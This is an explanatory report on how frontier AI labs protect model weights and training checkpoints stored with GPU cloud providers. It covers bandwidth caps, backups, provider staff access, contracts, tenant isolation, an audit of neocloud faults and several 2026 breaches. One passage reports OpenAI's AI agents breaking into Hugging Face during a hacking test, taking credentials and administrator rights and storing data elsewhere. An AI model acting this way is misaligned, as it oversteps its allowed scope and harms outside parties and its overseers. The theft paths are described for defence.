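Leaving out the optimizer state cuts the data a thief must copy to a seventh. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts that to a quarter, with some loss of quality, and people routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware. RAND therefore advises labs to assume 4-bit weights when they set limits, and to treat a model's effective size as no more than a tenth of its size in memory. A larger margin may be wise. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed far more for theft than for normal use, which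 could cut a transfer from months to days. Most of their experiments used small models.

The longer a transfer takes, the more chances the lab has to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability *p* of detection per day, so that a transfer lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* were 5% (an illustrative figure) and the thief could transfer 10 Mb/s, a theft of the full checkpoint would go unnoticed about 7% of the time, compared with 68% for the 16-bit weights and 91% for the 4-bit weights. Real detection is less regular, since a lab might miss a transfer for weeks and then find it in a single log review. Slowing a theft so that it takes a week achieves little if nobody is likely to look for it during that week.

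### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A lab can make its weights harder to move by capping the rate at which data can leave a protected area, though it can't do much by making the weights larger. This cap is called an outbound bandwidth limit, or egress limit. If hardware enforces it, the cap keeps working after other defences fail, because even an intruder with administrator rights has to use the same slow connection.

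In May 2025 Anthropic had preliminary limits of this kind around the systems that hold its weights, but it did not yet claim that they would stop a theft. It expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped in another way, by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems.

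For its SL4 benchmark, RAND goes further and suggests enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity, and limiting total output to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For 810 GB of 16-bit weights, that is about 10 kilobits per second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to take them all, or five years to take the 4-bit version. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

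The bandwidth limit belongs at the outer boundary of an area that contains both the GPUs and the storage. A limit between the GPUs and the storage would stop the training, because a single full checkpoint of the 405-billion-weight model would take 53 days to save at 10 Mb/s. That is about as long as the 54-day period of Llama 3 training that Meta recorded. Restarts need even more speed than saves. The Solar Open servers took 33 minutes on average to load their data, at a rate more than 100,000 times higher than 10 Mb/s.

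*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the task force mentioned above, bases its design on such a boundary. Every system that needs direct access to protected weights goes inside a weight enclave, an isolated zone in a single facility. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave, keeping it low enough to make theft impractical even if nobody detects the attempt. The draft gives no figures for the cap and lists the thresholds among its open questions.

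The design depends on the model being much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where it isn't. This assumption is reasonable for a training cluster, which mostly needs to send out logs, test scores and error reports, but doubtful for a popular chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a public service receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 27 million users would receive 810 GB a day, which is the size of the whole model.

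The lab could set a much stricter limit if it compressed the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by having the model rewrite them more briefly before compression. Daily output for the 27 million users would then fall to about 24 GB. But an intruder who used the whole allowance could still take the 4-bit weights in a little over eight days.

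For this reason, checkpoint storage should not share a boundary with the machines that serve the public. If it does, the bandwidth cap has to be loose enough for public traffic, so it gives the checkpoints little protection. A bandwidth cap also can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Backups and second sites

Keeping one copy outside the training site can undo most of the protection that a cap on outbound traffic provides. Suppose a lab caps traffic from the site at 10 Mb/s but keeps its backups in an object store that customers can reach from any region, such as CoreWeave's. The lab then has to exempt the backup connection from the cap, because sending one full checkpoint a day takes an average of 525 Mb/s. At that speed, a thief could copy out the 16-bit weights in less than three and a half hours. The backup itself is a bigger problem, because someone who steals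 it never has to get past the cap.

Evaluations elsewhere can need even more capacity. If a lab sent 810 GB of weights to another data centre for each of 120 evaluations a day, the connection would carry 9 Gb/s around the clock, and no useful cap could apply to it. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, several people, including a senior executive, must also approve each authorised copy of the full weights, which they could hardly do if software made a copy every 12 minutes. Running the evaluations inside the boundary and sending out only the scores would be safer.

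When a large transfer between sites is unavoidable, the draft SL5 standard requires encrypted physical media and forbids direct network links between enclaves. This is practical for an occasional milestone checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may rule out training a model across several sites, and they are asking for alternatives.

A lab that uses outside companies also depends on the security controls at those companies' boundaries. Anthropic requires third-party partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and separation from other systems. Its published summary does not mention outbound bandwidth limits, although the full requirements may. An encrypted backup at another company is much less of a concern if the keys stay inside the lab's boundary.

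### What a stolen checkpoint is worth

Stored checkpoints expose the model to people who do not control the training cluster, such as a backup operator, someone using a researcher's stolen account, or an intruder who arrives after the run has ended. Someone who already controls the whole cluster gains little from stored copies, because they can take the weights from its memory even if the storage is secure. In RAND's analysis, different types of attack can be independent routes to the weights, so stronger protection against one does not make up for a gap in another. A lab therefore has to secure both the cluster and the storage.

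Many of the checkpoints in a run are worth much less than the finished model, and one from the first few days is of little use. But the end of a run produces many nearly finished models. At the 14-minute interval worked out for Llama 3, about a hundred saves would fall on the last of the 54 days, each with at least 98% of that period's training done. Meta's averaging of late checkpoints would have made little sense if they had been much worse than the result. Keeping only a rolling window of recent saves doesn't help, since the newest are usually the most valuable.

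Even the last checkpoint of pretraining, known as a base model, has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and improves its reasoning and performance on long tasks. A checkpoint saved after that training is worth more, because a thief who steals a base model would still have to do the training, which can be expensive.

A base model has also had no safety training, so it has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. The advantage to a thief is limited, because a stolen finished model would not keep refusing for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Thiergart both warn that thieves could remove the safeguards from stolen weights. They would also run the model on their own machines, where, as Anthropic notes, the company could not monitor them.

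A lab may at least be able to recognise its model after a theft. Brown and colleagues tested watermarks, hidden patterns in the weights that help to show where a stolen model came from, and found them cheap and reasonably robust. But a lab that watermarks only the models it releases can't use the watermark to trace an intermediate checkpoint.

Fewer thieves would want the optimizer state, since even fine-tuning can start with a fresh optimizer. It is mainly useful to a rival company or government that has a large cluster and wants to continue the original run. For such a thief, a mid-training checkpoint may be worth more than the model's current abilities suggest, and worth moving seven times as much data.

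The last objection is that one shard is only part of a model. RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be meaningfully useful, but thinks a thief with about 25% might gain dangerous capabilities, partly because many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. These figures are expert judgements, and RAND expects they may change. The cap suggested for SL4 would let out 5% of the full 16-bit size per year. At that rate, a quarter of the 4-bit weights could leave in 15 months, so a lab that takes the 25% figure seriously would need a lower cap. On the same estimates, losing one server's 2% share of a checkpoint would be a minor incident, but most accounts that can read one shard can also read others.

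## What can the provider's staff and suppliers read?

Several kinds of provider staff can read a checkpoint, or give themselves access to it, unless encryption prevents it. Storage administrators have the most direct access. Cluster operators with root access, meaning unrestricted control of a server, can reach the storage through that server's connection, and backup operators handle complete copies as part of their job. A technician who replaces a drive normally gets only encrypted fragments. Providers restrain these people with approvals, logs and contracts. CoreWeave's published approval process covers the GPU servers but does not list the storage systems.

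### Who can reach a checkpoint

The table describes the usual design of provider-run storage. A particular provider may give any of these roles more access or less.

| Role | Path to a checkpoint | What would stop or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | Changes permissions, restores a snapshot or copies a volume elsewhere | Encryption with keys the administrator can't use; logs of administrative commands, sent to the lab |
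| Cluster operator with root access | Reads files through a server that already has the storage attached | No provider account on the server; customer approval and session recording |
| Key-service administrator | Lets another account use a key, but still needs the encrypted files | Separate staff for keys and storage; an alert to the lab when key permissions change |
| Storage vendor's support engineer | Opens a remote session with administrator rights, or receives diagnostic files | Remote access off by default; provider staff watching each session |
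| Data-centre technician | Removes a drive | Encryption at rest, with the key stored elsewhere; cameras and serial-number checks |
| Backup operator | Restores a backup to another machine | Encryption before the backup; a second person's approval for each restore |
| Subcontractor | Has the access of whichever role the work involves | The lab's approval of each subcontractor; the same rules and logs as for staff |

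Separating duties works when a thief would need the access of two of these roles, such as a key-service administrator who can't get the files and a technician who has a drive but no key. It does little against a storage administrator if the system automatically decrypts files for every reader it accepts, because that administrator can control which readers it accepts.

The storage vendor's role is the hardest to assess from outside. Vendors commonly monitor their systems remotely and log in to help with faults. In VAST's account of its cloud customers, Prickett gives an uptime figure for the "exabytes of systems we manage", which suggests that VAST keeps an operational role after the sale but doesn't show that its engineers can open customers' files. Prickett also describes separate administration for each tenant, with each customer's own managers issuing credentials and setting access policies.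 Someone at the provider still has to create the tenants and maintain the shared system.

Technicians pose less of a risk at CoreWeave than at many neoclouds. According to Nanos and colleagues, they are all CoreWeave's own employees, and the company was one of the few neoclouds that had not added capacity by reselling someone else's GPUs. CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance* describes locked cabinets, biometric entry for data-centre employees, cameras at the cages and aisles, and an escort for every visiting vendor. These measures protect drives but have no effect on an administrator who logs in from an office.

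### Why file permissions don't bind an administrator

The storage software enforces file permissions. When a training job opens a file, the software identifies the user making the request, checks the file's permissions for that user, and returns either the data or an error. Even strict permissions don't protect a lab from the people who run this software. An administrator can change the permissions, add an account, or restore a snapshot to a place where the lab's rules don't apply. Someone with root access to the storage servers can read the underlying data without going through the permission check.

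Root access to a GPU server has much the same effect. Root can act as any user on that server, including the account that runs the training job, and many file systems rely on the server to identify the user. Some storage systems refuse requests from root or require cryptographic proof of identity from each user. These measures make misuse harder, but a person with full control of the server can usually impersonate a job already running there.

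### CoreWeave's approval process

According to CoreWeave's April 2026 release note *Support Access Management*, its employees have no standing access to customers' environments and must request access for a limited time. By default, CoreWeave decides whether to approve these requests. Customers that want to make that decision themselves must ask CoreWeave to turn on the feature that allows it.

With the feature on, a request goes through these steps, which the customer guide, CoreWeave's *Support access management*, sets out in detail:

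1. An employee on CoreWeave's corporate network, using a device that the company monitors, files a request through Teleport, a program that controls and records administrative logins. The request states the reason and the permissions wanted.
2. Designated approvers at the lab have two hours to answer. If nobody does, the request lapses and CoreWeave gets no access.
3. If an approver agrees, the employee can work for up to eight hours. CoreWeave then ends the session.
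4. Teleport records the commands the employee runs.

The guide covers the lab's Kubernetes cluster (Kubernetes is the software that assigns jobs to servers) and the physical servers, but it does not list storage systems. On the cluster, employees can request either a read-only role, which cannot view stored credentials, or a role with full access. On a physical server, they typically log in to an account that can act as root. CoreWeave may well put its storage administrators through a similar process internally, and Nanos and colleagues describe Teleport as governing privileged access at the company generally. But a lab that has switched the feature on may not be asked before someone logs in to the machines that hold its checkpoints.

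The approval step protects the lab only if the lab checks requests carefully. CoreWeave requires customers to watch for requests at all times and does not count the wait for approval as downtime it is responsible for, which puts pressure on the lab to agree quickly. If a fault stopped a run the size of Llama 3's, on 16,384 GPUs, and CoreWeave's staff needed to log in to fix it, a two-hour wait would cost about $98,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, a price Nanos and colleagues use in an example. An approver who gets such a request at three in the morning is unlikely to question it for long. If the approval system itself fails and the need is urgent, CoreWeave asks for written approval by Slack or email instead, where an impostor may find it easier to pose as either side.

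Time limits help by making a stolen login useless by the next day, but an eight-hour session is still long enough to steal a large model. Copying the 16-bit weights of a 405-billion-weight model at one gigabit per second takes about 1.8 hours. A cap on outbound traffic therefore matters more than the length of a session.

### Logs the provider holds

Logs matter most when the lab suspects the provider's own staff, but in that case a log held by the provider is weak evidence. The staff under suspicion may be able to edit or delete it, or may work with people who can. The provider may also not have kept it. A lab that requests a log and receives it months after the events cannot tell whether a few lines are missing.

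A log that reaches the lab within seconds is better, since nobody at the provider can alter the lab's copy afterwards. CoreWeave can forward two of its three types of record in real time. One covers every access request, approval and refusal, and the other is the activity log of the Kubernetes cluster. CoreWeave doesn't commit to keeping either for the customer, so a lab that hasn't set up forwarding may lose them.

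Only the third type, the list of commands an employee ran, would show whether someone copied a checkpoint. CoreWeave supplies it only on request, within 24 hours, and keeps it available for 12 months. A lab can learn at once that a session has begun, but it must ask CoreWeave what happened in it and may wait up to a day for the answer.

CoreWeave also advertises its logs as immutable in its description of its security architecture. Immutability prevents later changes, but neither it nor forwarding can restore an event that the software never recorded. A lab can partly make up for this by comparing sources, such as checking every root login recorded on its own servers against an approval, and by raising an alarm when a log feed goes silent. It can't make that comparison for storage servers it has no access to.

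### How other providers handle staff access

Asking customers to approve staff access to their data is a practice older than the neoclouds. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers it through an optional feature called Customer Lockbox. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, an engineer who needs to see customer data must get approval first inside Microsoft and then from the customer, who has four days to answer. Access normally lasts up to eight hours, as at CoreWeave. The process does not apply when engineers respond to a major outage or come across customer data by accident while repairing the underlying platform. Storage faults can easily fall under either exception.

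Google Cloud sells a similar approval feature and a separate log of what its staff do with customer content, including the reason for each access. Both cover its object store, so Google's published terms offer a lab more on this point than CoreWeave's do. Amazon designed its rented servers so that its staff have no means to log in to the host or read a customer's memory, and it has written this into its service terms. Those servers therefore need no approval feature, but the commitment does not cover Amazon's object store, where a checkpoint depends on other controls.

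Red Hat, which runs a managed version of Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud, offers a service closer to CoreWeave's. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Approved access* describes how customers can approve or deny each access request from Red Hat's engineers. A customer who denies a request must give a justification, and the engineers then can't work directly on the affected systems. Red Hat's *Identity and access management* describes additional controls on staff. A manager must approve each new engineer's access, software removes access for people who leave or change jobs, and managers periodically approve the list of people who still have access. These controls catch forgotten accounts, which wouldn't appear in a customer's list of access requests.

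Two-person approval inside one company is a weaker version of the same idea. For example, the software company GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow* requires a manager in engineering or security to approve read-only access to production systems, while other engineers approve access that allows changes. Two-person approval stops a lone employee from acting unnoticed, but it gives the customer no say and does not protect against the company itself.

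Nanos and colleagues report that, unlike CoreWeave, the neoclouds Nebius and Crusoe keep a virtual-machine layer on their GPU servers even when one customer rents the whole machine. The layer makes it easier to replace machines and isolate networks. It also puts the provider's software beneath the lab's operating system, and whoever controls that software can ordinarily read the memory of everything running above it.

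### What bare metal changes

Frontier labs avoid this layer. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), they take bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust" policies (which grant no access merely because a request comes from inside the network), and generally give the neocloud's operators only read-only access to their own systems. SemiAnalysis talks to many labs and providers, so the claim deserves weight, but it is a single sentence with no named labs or figures.

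Read-only access stops an operator from changing a system, which protects a training run from sabotage and mistakes. It protects weights from theft only if the operator can't read them, for example if operators see temperatures and error counts but no files or credentials. CoreWeave's read-only Kubernetes role sets a modest limit of this kind by hiding stored credentials. The SemiAnalysis article also calls it bad design to let provider employees get privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission.

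A lab that rents bare metal and installs its own operating system can remove the provider's accounts, Kubernetes software and any virtual-machine layer from its servers. Doing so closes the route through root access that the table describes, and avoids faults such as one SemiAnalysis found in its tests, where a single provider key opened every server. The provider's staff still have some control, because each server contains a management controller, a separate computer through which they can restart and reconfigure the machine remotely. CoreWeave cuts the link between this controller and the customer's operating system, and gives very large customers access to the controllers of their own machines. The company still runs the building, the management network and the system that boots servers.

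Bare metal does not extend to provider-run storage, so each save still goes to machines that the provider's administrators control. The data may also be readable on the way, since CoreWeave's shared file system does not support encryption in transit. In principle, someone who controlled a server's network processor, which CoreWeave runs, could observe a checkpoint as it left the machine. A lab that wants the full benefit of bare metal has to run the storage itself or encrypt its checkpoints before they leave its servers.

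### What the contracts allow

Two of CoreWeave's large contracts are public because the company had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They differ in what CoreWeave may do with customer data.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is stricter. CoreWeave may access, use or share the data in OpenAI's environment only as far as the law compels it to, and must give written notice first. The agreement makes no exception for maintenance or support. CoreWeave also promises to retain none of OpenAI's data, under security standards whose text is not public.

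CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, lets CoreWeave access data "as necessary to provide the Services". A storage administrator who opens a directory to investigate a fault would probably breach OpenAI's terms but not Meta's. CoreWeave's general policy is similar to Meta's terms and allows employees to access customer data as needed for critical operations.

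OpenAI's clause may not cover every checkpoint. It protects data in the "Customer Environment", which means whatever OpenAI deploys or manages on the bare-metal service. This clearly includes files on storage that OpenAI manages. It probably also includes files on a storage system that CoreWeave administers, but the order forms that would describe the storage are not public.

Other terms in the OpenAI agreement affect how far a lab can check on its provider or ask for more:

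- OpenAI may probe and test the security of CoreWeave's systems, but has to give CoreWeave the results and keep them confidential.
- A request for stricter security than the current standards counts as a request for a new feature, for which OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin.
- CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval to subcontract any core part of the service, except to its own affiliates, and is liable for what subcontractors do. The filing blacks out the names of those already approved.

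A provider that could owe large damages has good reason to keep its promises and supervise its staff. In the OpenAI agreement, the general cap on damages does not apply to a breach of confidentiality, but a breach of the security standards has its own cap, which is redacted. Under the Meta agreement, a breach of the privacy and security sections does not count as a breach of confidentiality, so damages for it are capped. Damages would not recover stolen weights, however, and a lab can claim them only if it discovers the theft.

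Terms for other clouds often concern personal data rather than model weights. In its data-processing addendum, NVIDIA promises to process personal data only on the customer's instructions or as the law requires. Weights are not obviously personal data, so a lab that relies on a standard privacy addendum may have no promise that covers its checkpoints.

### Are the provider's staff insiders?

A lab's security policy may not promise protection against the provider's employees, even if its contract covers them. Anthropic's safety policy excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard promises to protect against, and defines them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka argued that most readers would take this to mean perhaps 50 to 100 of Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated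 that counting people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000.

Anthropic employees replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments too, and that its policy did exclude theft led by a cloud provider's executives. They also said they did not believe thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights. That and Habryka's estimate can both be right, because most of the roles in the table are not authorised to read a checkpoint but have access to a system from which they might be able to reach one, and Anthropic's wording at the time covered access to systems. One of the employees agreed that the policy should be clearer and said the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights.

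Access by a provider's staff and suppliers matters more when the provider is also a competitor. SpaceX reports in its stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it rents capacity in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, while it trains its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. This doesn't show that Anthropic stores checkpoints there, or that SpaceX would misuse them. But a lab has less reason to rely on approval by a provider's own managers when those managers work for a rival.

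A neutral provider can have customers who compete with each other. CoreWeave serves OpenAI and Meta, and in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use CoreWeave's data centres to build and deploy Claude, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* forbids people assigned to its work by professional-services subcontractors from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time, unless OpenAI agrees in writing. It also requires screening before they start. The published part of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave contains no equivalent rules for storage administrators, but the security exhibit, where such rules would most likely be, was not published.

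### When a government demands the data

A court or government agency can order a provider to hand over a customer's data, and no feature that requires the customer's approval for staff access will prevent it. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, for example, does not apply to legal demands. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider may have to produce data it controls even if the data is stored in another country.

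The OpenAI agreement requires CoreWeave to help OpenAI seek a protective order and to disclose only what its lawyers consider legally necessary. A secrecy order could still prevent CoreWeave from telling OpenAI anything. European law addresses requests from foreign governments for non-personal data held in the EU, a category that would normally include weights. Cloudflare's *Data Act Addendum (EU Data Act)* extends the company's procedures for handling such requests to cover non-personal data as well as personal data.

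These procedures can delay or narrow a disclosure. If the provider's storage system decrypts files automatically, the provider can hand over readable copies of every checkpoint on it. But if the lab encrypted the checkpoints before storing them and kept the keys, the provider can hand over only ciphertext, and the authorities have to go to the lab for readable copies.

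## Have other customers or outside attackers reached data stored on GPU clouds?

Both other customers and outside attackers have reached data stored on GPU clouds, although none of the published cases involves a frontier lab's checkpoint. In 2026, testers with ordinary customer access saw information about other tenants through misconfigured storage, and read other tenants' data through faults elsewhere. Criminals who broke into Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses, reached some customers' "incomplete models". Intruders who can change files could also alter a checkpoint, which a lab's own servers may then load when a training run restarts.

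### How storage keeps tenants apart

A provider that keeps several tenants' data on shared systems normally relies on four controls.

- Network isolation limits which machines can contact the storage servers. Each tenant usually gets a virtual network, called an overlay, which runs over cables and switches that everyone shares, called the underlay. A tenant should be able to reach storage only through its own overlay.
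- Volume permissions link each volume, a separately managed portion of the storage, to the tenants that may see or attach it.
- Client identity is how a file system knows which user on a tenant's machine wants to open a file, so that it can apply that file's permissions.
- Access tokens and keys do the same job for an object store. Each request carries proof that the sender holds a secret, and the store checks what that secret allows.

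An object store grants access based on a secret, so the machine that sends a request does not have to be trusted. But a leaked secret usually works from any machine that can reach the store.

Many file systems rely on the client machine to identify the user. In the traditional mode of NFS, a standard network file-sharing protocol, the machine attaches a user number to each request, and the storage server accepts it without proof. That was reasonable in the 1980s, when one university or company ran all the machines and few people had root access. On a bare-metal GPU cloud, every tenant has root access to its own servers and can make them send any user number. If the storage refuses requests from root, a tenant can still send another user's number.

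File permissions of this kind still stop a researcher from accidentally deleting a colleague's checkpoints, but they can't keep tenants out of each other's files. Only network isolation and volume permissions do that, and if a provider gets either wrong, there may be no other protection.

A provider can avoid relying on the client. Kerberos requires each user to prove their identity with a temporary cryptographic ticket. This is awkward on a training cluster, where a job that runs for weeks needs fresh tickets on thousands of machines. Some systems, including Lustre, can instead identify each tenant by its network and confine it to its own part of the file system. This works as long as no tenant can send traffic that appears to come from another tenant's network.

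The network processors described earlier, which often enforce the separation between tenants, can have the same weakness. Nanos and colleagues point out that one common type, Nvidia's BlueField card, in its default mode trusts whoever administers the server, who in a GPU cloud is often the tenant. They checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server where the tenant's side could reach the card's internal computer. Reinstalling the server does not reset the card, so one tenant's changes could remain when the next tenant's checkpoints pass through it.

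### The SemiAnalysis audit

The best evidence on how well these controls work comes from SemiAnalysis, which tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and published the results in August. The testers mostly checked for outdated software and wrong settings. They looked only for weaknesses already public, some for more than three years. They used AI models to help build demonstrations.

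| Where the fault was | What the testers reached |
|---|---|
| Storage servers that did not properly enforce permissions on volumes | Metadata about other tenants |
| Storage set up wrongly on the virtual network, so that customers could reach the underlay | Metadata about other tenants |
| Networks between servers, with missing or wrong isolation settings | Metadata, such as the names of other customers' machines |
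| Server management networks left open to tenants | Metadata about other tenants |
| Monitoring dashboards with excessive access | Logs and measurements from every tenant of one provider |
| Containers and virtual machines on shared servers | Root access, from which the testers demonstrated an attack on neighbours |
| Kubernetes services with wrong network settings | Other tenants' readable data, including traffic to public AI services |
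| Several of these faults together, at one provider | The ability to run code in another tenant's environment |

Only the first two rows concern storage directly, and SemiAnalysis describes each in a single line without saying how many providers were affected. Neither shows that anyone could open another tenant's checkpoint. Storage metadata typically includes the names, sizes, owners and last-modified times of volumes or files. A lab's metadata could reveal roughly how large its model is and how often the training run saves checkpoints.

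Still, a server that wrongly lets a stranger list volumes may also let the stranger attach one. SemiAnalysis does not say whether its testers tried. On one cluster's InfiniBand network, the fast internal network that links GPU servers, they saw 532 machine names and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers, and stopped there. The findings may therefore be limited to metadata partly because the testers chose not to go further.

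One of the monitoring faults also exposed details of storage. A provider gave each customer a dashboard that showed only that customer's data, but the dashboard fetched it with a key that could read every customer's records. The testers found, among other things, how much storage each directory used. Anyone watching that figure could tell when a checkpoint was saved, and the directory's name might identify the project.

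The Kubernetes faults exposed readable data and credentials, which makes them more worrying for checkpoints than the two storage findings. At the provider with the worst combination of faults, the testers found three possible ways to obtain other tenants' credentials and run code in their environments. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two tenants they controlled. Kubernetes often holds the credentials that training jobs need to open their storage, so an intruder who obtained a job's credentials could read its checkpoints even if the storage system enforced every permission correctly.

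According to SemiAnalysis, the faults exposed information about banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a large economy. SemiAnalysis names neither the labs nor the providers that failed to keep tenants separate, so a lab can't tell from the article whether its own provider was affected. It does name Microsoft's Azure, but for running an outdated Nvidia driver.

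SemiAnalysis reported its findings to all the providers. In every case it either received written confirmation of a fix or verified the fix itself, and no provider took longer than the 90 days SemiAnalysis allowed. It does not say how many fixes it verified itself, and written confirmation is weaker evidence than verification. The provider with the worst faults needed several reminders over a few months.

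The results don't show how common such faults are in paying customers' clusters. The providers knew who would be testing the machines they supplied, so they had a reason to take extra care. But haste could also have made the test clusters less secure than customers' clusters. One provider said an InfiniBand key was missing because it had rushed to hand over a cluster that was not yet ready for production.

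Frontier labs have some protection from these faults because, as described earlier, they rent bare-metal clusters, so no other customer's containers run on their servers. They may still share a storage system, a management network or a monitoring service with other customers.

### Replies from the industry

The provider with the worst faults was using vCluster, software that divides one Kubernetes cluster among several tenants. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts the findings and attributes the faults to the provider's configuration. The provider had chosen Shared Nodes, a mode in which each tenant gets its own control software but tenants' jobs can run on the same servers. vCluster's documentation recommends this mode only where tenants trust one another, such as departments of one company, and tells cloud providers to use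 Private Nodes, which gives each tenant separate servers.

SemiAnalysis reports the same thing, so the defence is fair, though vCluster also benefits if providers adopt Private Nodes and buy its related products. vCluster adds that CoreWeave's first platform also put tenants on shared servers, and that CoreWeave later spent years building a replacement. The difference between the two modes also matters for storage, because a server running two tenants' jobs may have both tenants' volumes attached, and someone who escapes from a container can then reach both.

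Patrick Wendell, co-founder of Databricks, a data company and large GPU cloud customer, made a similar criticism in November 2026, writing that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to isolate tenants or secure a data centre. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Wendell evaluated several and found only one secure enough for customers' work. Prior infers that this was Nebius, which Databricks uses. Wendell published no test results, so his remark mainly suggests that the problems SemiAnalysis found are not limited to a few unusually careless companies.

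### Exposures and break-ins

In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link on GitHub for downloading open-source models. The link contained an Azure access token that covered the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and internal messages. Anyone with the link could also change and delete files. Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed.

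The storage system had worked as designed, but someone had made the token too broad and set it to last until 2051. Users could create tokens of this type without contacting Azure, so administrators had no central list of them to check. A lab that shares a checkpoint through a link faces the same risk unless the link's token covers only that checkpoint, permits only reading and expires soon.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to SemiAnalysis, the agents got their first credentials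 from a program that processes uploaded datasets, and later gained administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters.

The agents also used a GPU cloud as a base for the attack. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a customer of Modal, a cloud platform for AI, had left open an environment where anyone on the internet could run code. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited no flaw in Modal's own systems. If so, the agents got in through a customer's mistake and did not break the separation between tenants. OpenAI also found that the agents had used an account on another public service to store data. Stolen files can therefore end up in an ordinary cloud account, and the traffic to it may look legitimate.

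OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done, partly because it had noticed their activity late. According to SemiAnalysis's timeline, the attack on Hugging Face began on July 9, and OpenAI discovered its agents' activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

The Fireworks AI break-ins came closer to the theft of a checkpoint. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, which included keys and tokens for other services, according to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026). At first Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On November 9, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets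 and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

The meaning of "incomplete models" is unclear. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, calls them unfinished model weights, which would fit checkpoints from training still under way. The English phrase could also mean that the intruder reached only some of a model's files. Fireworks also has not said whose models they were or how large they were. Its main business is open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the secret part may have been what customers' training added.

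A second break-in at Fireworks started at a cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on October 23 criminals attacked a company hosting Fireworks' research machines. By the next day they had used that access to reach the machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files. Fireworks has not named the provider or explained how the intruders got from the provider's systems to its own. The case still confirms that a break-in at a provider can quickly spread to its customers.

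Fireworks then moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection, and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. It linked the activity to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models. Such groups want working accounts and computing power, and Greig cites cases in which they ran up more than $100,000 of charges in a day. They may also find model weights while using this access, and could sell them.

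*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists another breach in November 2026, at Lightning AI, which runs a platform for training models. It mentions the breach in a single line, without detailing what the intruders reached, so it isn't evidence either way about stored checkpoints.

### Would anyone notice a stolen checkpoint?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights, but that finding predates the Fireworks break-ins. Even at the time, it was weak evidence of safety, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place and doesn't interrupt the training run. A lab would have to find the theft in its logs or come across its model somewhere else.

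Several 2026 cases show how easily an intrusion can go undetected. David reports that an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. None of Uber's alerts went off, and Uber learned of the intrusion from Fireworks two days later. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who stole customers' prompts from three AI hosting companies over several months. A thief needs continuous access to steal prompts but has to copy a checkpoint only once.

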